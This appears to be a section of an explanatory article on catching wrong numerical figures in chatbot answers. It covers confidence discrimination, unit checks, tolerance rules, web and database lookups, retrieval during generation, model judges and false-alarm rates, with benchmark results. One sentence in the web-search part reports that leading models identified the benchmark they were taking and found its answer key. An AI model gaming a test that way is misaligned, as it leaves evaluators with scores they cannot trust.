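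Others doubt that models can avoid most errors by recognising what they don't know. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that models have become more accurate mostly by knowing more facts, not by getting better at recognising which ones they don't know. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that always states 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which answers are wrong.

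Reported AUROC values for how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers to factual questions are typically 0.70 to 0.85. In one simulation, a model gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 percent by withholding doubtful answers, the model must also withhold 52 percent of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28 percent of its correct answers, and the loss falls below 5 percent only at 0.95 or higher.

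The trivia results from Meyer and colleagues are around that level, but they come from a small set of fairly easy questions. The AA-Omniscience leaderboard is better evidence of progress. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of wrong answers was at least 25 points lower than GPT-5.5's, but its share of correct answers was at most about 9 points higher. Greater factual knowledge can't explain most of that difference in errors, so at least one developer seems to have made its model better at declining questions it would get wrong.

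Other researchers think that models already represent whether a statement is true and that better probes will find this representation. Yona and colleagues doubt that one such representation covers all rare facts. They prefer that models express uncertainty in proportion to how much their answers vary. A model that gives varying figures for Telesto would then express uncertainty, but one that always gives 20 km would still sound certain.

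For famous figures, the main difficulty is that errors are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 such figures, 50 of them wrong, and its self-assessment works as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5's did on trivia. It would flag 24 of the errors and about 1,550 correct answers. In practice there would probably be fewer false alarms, because models assign higher confidence to famous facts. The 1,550 unneeded searches may be acceptable if a flag only makes the chatbot look the figure up, but if it makes the chatbot decline to answer, users lose about 65 correct figures for every wrong one they avoid.

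## Which outside checks catch a wrong figure before the reader sees it?

Suppose a chatbot drafts this answer: "The Moon is 384,400 miles away and 3,474.8 km wide." The width is right, but 384,400 is the distance in kilometres. If asked again, the model may repeat the mistake. An outside check compares the draft with something the model didn't write, such as a table, a web page or a fixed rule.

### One sentence, step by step

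A full check of the draft has six steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims and writes each one down as an entity, an attribute, a value, a unit and a date.
2. A program looks up the reference value for that entity and attribute.
3. A calculator puts both values in the same unit.
4. The program compares them, within a tolerance.
5. It removes digits that the reference value or the wording doesn't support.
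6. It corrects the figure, flags it or withholds it.

| | Distance | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The Moon | The Moon |
| Attribute | Average distance from Earth, centre to centre | Mean diameter |
| Stated value and unit | 384,400 miles | 3,474.8 km |
| Date | None needed | None needed |
| Reference value | 384,400 km | 3,474.8 km |
| Stated value in km | 618,632 km | 3,474.8 km |
| Relative error | +61% | 0 |
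| Result | Correct the unit | Keep, but round to 3,475 km |

Extraction takes the most judgement, because the draft's only words for the quantities are "away" and "wide". If the model writes down "current distance" instead of "average distance", the lookup will return a figure that changes by the hour.

The Moon's width of 3,474.8 km exactly matches the reference value, which is twice the usual mean radius of 1,737.4 km. But the decimal adds nothing, because the Moon is about 4 km wider at the equator than from pole to pole, and "wide" doesn't specify which diameter.

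The program can safely correct the distance because the wrong figure has exactly the same digits as the reference value. The reader then sees "The Moon is on average 384,400 km (238,855 miles) away and 3,475 km wide." If two good sources disagreed, the program would do better to flag the figure instead of correcting it. If it found no reference value, it could use the model's self-checks and withhold the figure when those checks indicated that it might be wrong.

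### How close is close enough?

Benchmarks use margins of 1 or 5 percent, which are too loose for this purpose. A better tolerance depends on how well astronomers know the value and how exactly the answer states it:

accept if |stated − reference| ≤ 2u + h

Here u is the standard uncertainty of the reference value, and h is half a unit in the last significant digit of the answer. The check therefore allows a larger error in rounded answers than in exact ones.

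| Answer | Reference value | Difference | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ganymede is 5,268 km across" | 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km | 5.6 km | 7.3 km | Accept |
| "Ganymede is about 5,300 km across" | 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km | 37.6 km | 56.8 km | Accept |
| "Ganymede is 5,622 km across" | 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km | 359.6 km | 7.3 km | Reject |
| "Jupiter's equatorial radius is 69,911 km" | 71,492 ± 4 km | 1,581 km | 8.5 km | Reject |
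| "Ganymede is 5,262.417 km across" | 5,262.4 ± 3.4 km | 0.017 km | 6.8 km | Accept |

The rule catches the mix-up between Jupiter's mean and equatorial radii, which a 5 percent margin lets through. It doesn't catch the invented decimals in the last row, so the program needs a separate rule that limits the number of digits and would shorten the figure to 5,262 km. Counts, such as the number of Saturn's moons, need an exact match and a date.

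### Rules that need no lookup

Some errors are large enough to catch by checking the figure against a fixed range. The Moon is always between about 357,000 and 407,000 km from Earth, so a draft that gives the distance as 384,400 miles (618,632 km) must be wrong. The same check catches "238,855 km" and "384,400 metres".

Ranges work badly for quantities that vary a lot, such as the distance to Mars, where they catch little besides misplaced decimal points.

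Comparing a figure with those for other bodies can be a stricter check. Ganymede is the widest moon in the solar system, so a program that uses its diameter as the upper limit will reject "5,622 km" as the diameter of any moon. It will accept "2,631 km", which is Ganymede's radius, as a diameter because many moons are smaller than that.

These rules run almost instantly and give the same result every time. However, someone has to write them for each attribute, and they only show that a figure is wrong. Dividing the figure by a reference value can then suggest why. For example, a ratio of 1.609 suggests that kilometres were labelled as miles.

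### Searching the web

Nobody has written a rule for most facts, so the obvious next check is a web search. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, but they give no figures for those scores. The best model without tools got 55.3 percent right.

Their questions also suit search unusually well, because each one comes with web pages that contain the answer, and Haas and colleagues had already removed numeric questions on which the sources clearly disagreed. The answers to a published test may also be online. Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026) point out in *DRBENCHER* that leading models have worked out which benchmark they were taking and found the answer key.

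Cheng and colleagues built a harder test, FACTS Search, with 1,884 questions. Every model used the same search engine. Many of the questions need several lookups, such as one that asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years. The researchers also dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. These are some of the results, in percent except for the last column:

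| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 11.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 9.9 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 62.4 | 24.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |

Claude 4.5 Opus got fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5, but it gave fewer wrong answers than either. Searching more didn't reliably help, since Gemini 3 Pro led with fewer searches than most of the other models.

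Finding the Moon's width takes one lookup, so a chatbot should do much better on it than these scores suggest. The main danger is a page with a wrong figure. A checker that relied on Space.com's page for children would replace the Moon's correct distance of 238,855 miles with 230,600. Requiring two pages to agree would help, unless one had copied the other.

### Looking it up in a database

A database can store each value with its entity, attribute and unit, so a program doesn't have to pick the right number out of a paragraph. Wikidata, a database that volunteers edit, has a code for every entity and every attribute. Lee and colleagues use its mass and radius entries to calculate a planet's surface gravity. A checker could also look up the Moon's radius there, but would have to double it before comparing it with a diameter.

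Google has made the most visible effort to connect language models to structured data. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried two methods of linking Google's open Gemma models to Data Commons, a collection of more than 250 billion data points from the United Nations, census bureaus and similar sources. The resulting models are called DataGemma.

In retrieval interleaved generation, the model writes a figure from memory and, next to it, a plain-English question that the figure should answer. Software then turns the question into a database query. It finds the statistic by similarity of meaning, the place by matching names, and the type of question with hand-written patterns. The reader sees the database value beside the model's figure. About 400 training examples were enough to train the models to write these questions alongside their figures.

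In retrieval-augmented generation, a small model first turns the user's question into several simple ones. Software fetches the matching tables, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, reads them and writes the answer.

Showing the model's figure next to the database's makes an error visible, but it leaves the comparison to the reader, who could easily take "384,400 miles" and "384,400 km" for a match. The method can also produce odd precision, as in a sample answer about renewable energy that gives the share in 2000 as "around 16.87%". The exact digits come from the database, while "around" seems left over from the model's rougher estimate. A program could fix this by rounding the figure or dropping "around".

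Choosing the right attribute was difficult too. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model the full list of Data Commons statistics to choose from, it became much worse at finding the relevant ones. Sometimes the database had few relevant statistics, and a broad phrase like "healthiest countries" matched too many.

Data Commons is also limited in coverage. It has far fewer statistics for other countries than for the United States, and it collects public statistics, not astronomical data. A checker can use it for Poland's GDP if the query specifies which kind of GDP, but needs JPL's table for Ganymede.

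Google Research's *Grounding AI in reality with a little help from Data Commons* called DataGemma an "experimental set of open models". Google has since made the Data Commons database available to other models. Shah (2025), in *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, announced software that lets AI agents query the database through a standard format for connecting to outside tools. Developers had to run this software themselves until February 2026, when Google began hosting a free version. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, suggests using it to rank the countries of eastern Europe by GDP, but gives no accuracy figures.

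Some figures have to be calculated because no table could list them for every date. Nasios (2026), in *Solarsystem*, describes a small program that computes the positions of the planets at any given time. Its directions to the planets differ from JPL's by less than half an arcminute on average, about a sixtieth of the Moon's apparent width. For noon on January 1, 2020, it puts the Earth 0.98 astronomical units from the Sun and Mars 1.59, with an angle of about 114 degrees between them as seen from the Sun. The distance from Earth to Mars was therefore:

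√(0.98² + 1.59² − 2 × 0.98 × 1.59 × cos 114°) ≈ 2.18 astronomical units

That is about 326 million km. A chatbot that gave the popular average of 225 million km for that day would have been 31 percent too low.

### Fetching facts while writing

All these checks start from a figure that the model has already produced. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, trained small models to fetch facts as they write, so that they would rarely need to recall a figure at all. It works as follows:

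1. The model writes normally until it produces a marker that means a fact belongs here.
2. The software takes the model's activations at that point and uses them as a search query.
3. It finds the closest match in a store of facts and pastes the stored text into the answer.
4. The model continues from there.

During training, the researchers did not make the model predict the facts themselves, so it learned when to look something up but had little reason to memorise it. The store it used for lookups held about 240 million snippets from Wikipedia.

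A model with 360 million parameters that could look things up in a store scored 21.7 percent on SimpleQA Verified. With the store switched off, it scored 0.5 percent, so nearly all its correct answers depended on the store. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, scored 1.3 percent. Feldman and colleagues note that 21.7 percent is about level with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison is uneven because those models answered from memory.

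They also examined 100 answers to questions about less famous subjects, 45 of which were wrong. In 32 of those cases, the model looked something up but got the wrong text. In 12, it never looked up the answer, and in only one case it found the right text but misused it. Copying a retrieved fact is evidently much easier than finding it. However, most of these answers were names, so the model could not drop a unit when copying them, as it could with a figure.

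Forcing the chatbot to search before every answer fixed half of the 12 missing answers. Across all 1,399 questions, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct ones wrong.

Checking numbers depends a lot on what the store contains. The instructions for building it required enough words for each number to make sense alone, such as "25 medals in total" instead of "25". The Moon's distance should therefore be stored as "384,400 km". In a check of 790 entries, about a tenth of the faulty ones contained too little text. If an entry held only "384,400", the model would have to supply the unit and could write "384,400 miles" again.

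### How a lookup goes wrong

A checker can look up the wrong entry because many names refer to more than one thing. Feldman and colleagues asked their model who wrote *Rage*, expecting Jonathan Kellerman, and it answered Bob Woodward. At least five books have that title, so the question was as much to blame as the search. Similarly, Europa is a moon of Jupiter about 3,100 km wide, and 52 Europa is an asteroid about a tenth of that size. A checker that looked up the asteroid would reject a correct answer about the moon. It can guard against this by requiring the entry to be a moon of Jupiter.

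A lookup can also find the right entity but return the wrong attribute. When asked for the screenwriter of the silent film *Mary's Ankle*, the CO-LMLM model looked up the year, the genre and the director, but not the screenwriter. Similarly, a lookup for a moon's diameter might return its radius, its polar diameter or its distance from its planet. The radius and polar diameter are both plausible values for a diameter, so a range check may not reject them.

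The database entry used to check a figure may be out of date. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark, DRBENCHER, from Wikidata and specialist databases, and had experts check all 354 questions. They found faults in 86, and in 30 of those the database entry was stale or incorrect. Twenty-two of the 30 were about company finances, where figures change every quarter. An entry for a moon's diameter is much less likely to be out of date than one for its planet's moon count, because the count changes more often.

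Model results on the questions that passed this review show why the lookup is worth doing despite these problems. Each question describes something, such as a mountain, without naming it and asks for a number calculated from its properties, such as the air pressure at the summit. A model has to identify the mountain, find its height and do the calculation. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the subject 86 percent of the time but gave the right final number only 20 percent.

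Lee and colleagues call the main cause "property retrieval", meaning that the model recalled a wrong or approximate value from memory. It accounted for 39 to 64 percent of failures, depending on the model. It was the most common cause for five of the six models and a close second to misidentifying the subject for Qwen3. Lee and colleagues instructed the models to reason step by step and gave them no search tool.

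These percentages don't apply to short reference answers, because the questions have several steps and the researchers had removed the ones that another model could usually solve, even with tools. But knowing which mountain a question is about doesn't guarantee knowing its height. Calculation errors accounted for at most a fifth of any model's failures, so a calculator alone would have fixed few of the answers.

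### Letting a model judge the evidence

In many systems, a language model also compares the claim with the evidence and decides whether the claim is true. Researchers first used this approach to grade long answers. FActScore, from 2023, splits a biography into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, runs Google searches for each fact instead. Feldman and colleagues' 360-million-parameter model scored 33.3 on FActScore, compared with 11.9 for the ordinary model, so most of the facts in its biographies still failed the check.

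Splitting the sentence helps with our draft because one half is right and the other is wrong. The judge may still miss the wrong unit, because a page that gives the Moon's distance as 384,400 kilometres contains the same digits as the faulty claim.

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, tested whether models detect altered numbers. They took 260 true and 604 false claims from QuanTemp, a collection of real numerical claims from fact-checking organisations, each paired with evidence, and changed the numbers in various ways. In their opening example, the evidence gives a company's revenue as 5,000,000 dollars, but a model accepted as true an altered claim with the figure "fifty million".

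The table shows results, in percent, for models given instructions but no examples. The altered numbers in the third column are 10 percent too high and written out in words. Those in the fourth column are random but have as many digits as the originals.

| Model | True claims accepted | 10% increase caught | Random number caught | Rounded true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 56.8 | 78.9 | 81.2 |
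| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.3 | 68.5 | 91.1 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 73.2 | 90.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no thinking | 82.7 | 83.6 | 96.7 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5 | 76.2 | 86.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 |

GPT-5 was best at catching figures that the researchers had raised by 10 percent, but it also rejected almost a quarter of the unaltered true claims, so some of its catches come from a general tendency to reject claims. Gemini rejected many true claims after the researchers rounded the number and put "about" in front of it. That is a serious fault in a checker for reference answers, where rounding is often appropriate.

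Another test replaced the numbers in each claim with # signs, which left no figure to check against the evidence. The best model rejected only 26 percent of these claims. Many models apparently filled in the missing number from the evidence and then accepted the claim. A judge that does this could also miss a wrong unit, such as "miles" where the evidence says "km".

Showing the models examples of altered numbers made them stricter, which helped only partly. Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking caught 87 percent of the figures raised by 10 percent, up from 83, but accepted only 63 percent of the unaltered true claims, down from 72. One model had dismissed the difference between $330,000 and $300,000 as minor, but treated it as decisive after seeing the examples. A better prompt can't settle which reading is right, because that depends on how large a difference someone chooses to tolerate.

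Most claims in QuanTemp are harder to check than a moon's diameter, and the evidence is long and messy. Even so, subtracting one number from the other would have caught "fifty million" every time. It seems best to have a language model extract the claim and ordinary code compare the numbers. The model can still extract the wrong unit, but a developer can spot that in the extracted record much more easily than they can find out why a judge wrote "true".

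### How many warnings are real?

Outside checks raise many false alarms when errors are rare, just as self-checks do. Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 figures, of which 3 percent are wrong, and flags 90 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. It flags 270 of the 300 errors and 485 of the 9,700 correct figures, so only 36 percent of its 755 flags are real errors. Of the 9,245 figures it doesn't flag, only 30, or 0.3 percent, are wrong.

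In general, if e is the share of wrong figures, c the share of those that the checker catches and f the false-alarm rate:

share of flags that are real = c × e / (c × e + f × (1 − e))

All the rates in this table are invented:

| Figures that are wrong | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | Flags that are real errors | Unflagged figures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90% | 5% | 36% | 0.3% |
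| 0.3% | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 3% | 90% | 0.5% | 85% | 0.3% |

The second row is probably closer to the situation for famous figures like the Moon's distance, and 19 in 20 flags in that row are false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more than catching the last few errors. If 3 percent of figures were wrong, a checker with GPT-5's rates from NumPert would be right in only about 10 percent of its flags.

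Suppose the checker in the first row replaces every flagged figure with its own, and each false alarm comes from a bad lookup, such as one for the wrong moon. It fixes 270 errors but introduces 485, raising the share of wrong figures from 3 to 5.2 percent. Under these assumptions, automatic replacement reduces errors only if more than f / (c + f), or about 5.3 percent, of the figures were wrong to begin with.

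A second check on the flagged figures removes most of the false alarms. If it has the same rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, it again flags 243 of the 270 errors but only about 24 of the 485 false alarms. Replacing only the figures flagged twice leaves about 0.8 percent of all figures wrong. Independence is hard to achieve, though. Two searches that both confuse the moon Europa with the asteroid of the same name count as one check, and so do two websites that copied the same typo.

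### Cost and delay

A developer can check some figures with a range rule or a lookup in a local table, either of which takes a tiny fraction of a second. JPL's table of moon sizes, for example, is short enough to keep in memory, so checking Ganymede's width takes little more time than extracting the claim.

Web search takes more time and computation because each search adds a delay and more text for the model to process. The models in FACTS Search made three to five searches per question. Large tables can add even more text. In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment, the prompts with tables from Data Commons averaged 38,000 tokens and reached 348,000, even though an answer might contain only one figure. A query for a single value avoids most of this overhead.

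Fetching facts during writing can be fast. Feldman and colleagues measured 2.2 milliseconds to form a query from the model's activations, compared with 28.6 milliseconds when a similar model wrote the query in words. Neither time includes the search itself.

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 877 thinking tokens on claims it misjudged and 635 on those it got right. Harder claims probably need more thought, so the extra thinking may not have caused the errors. But if a judge writes hundreds of tokens about whether 384,400 miles equals 384,400 km, the developer should use a calculator for that check instead.
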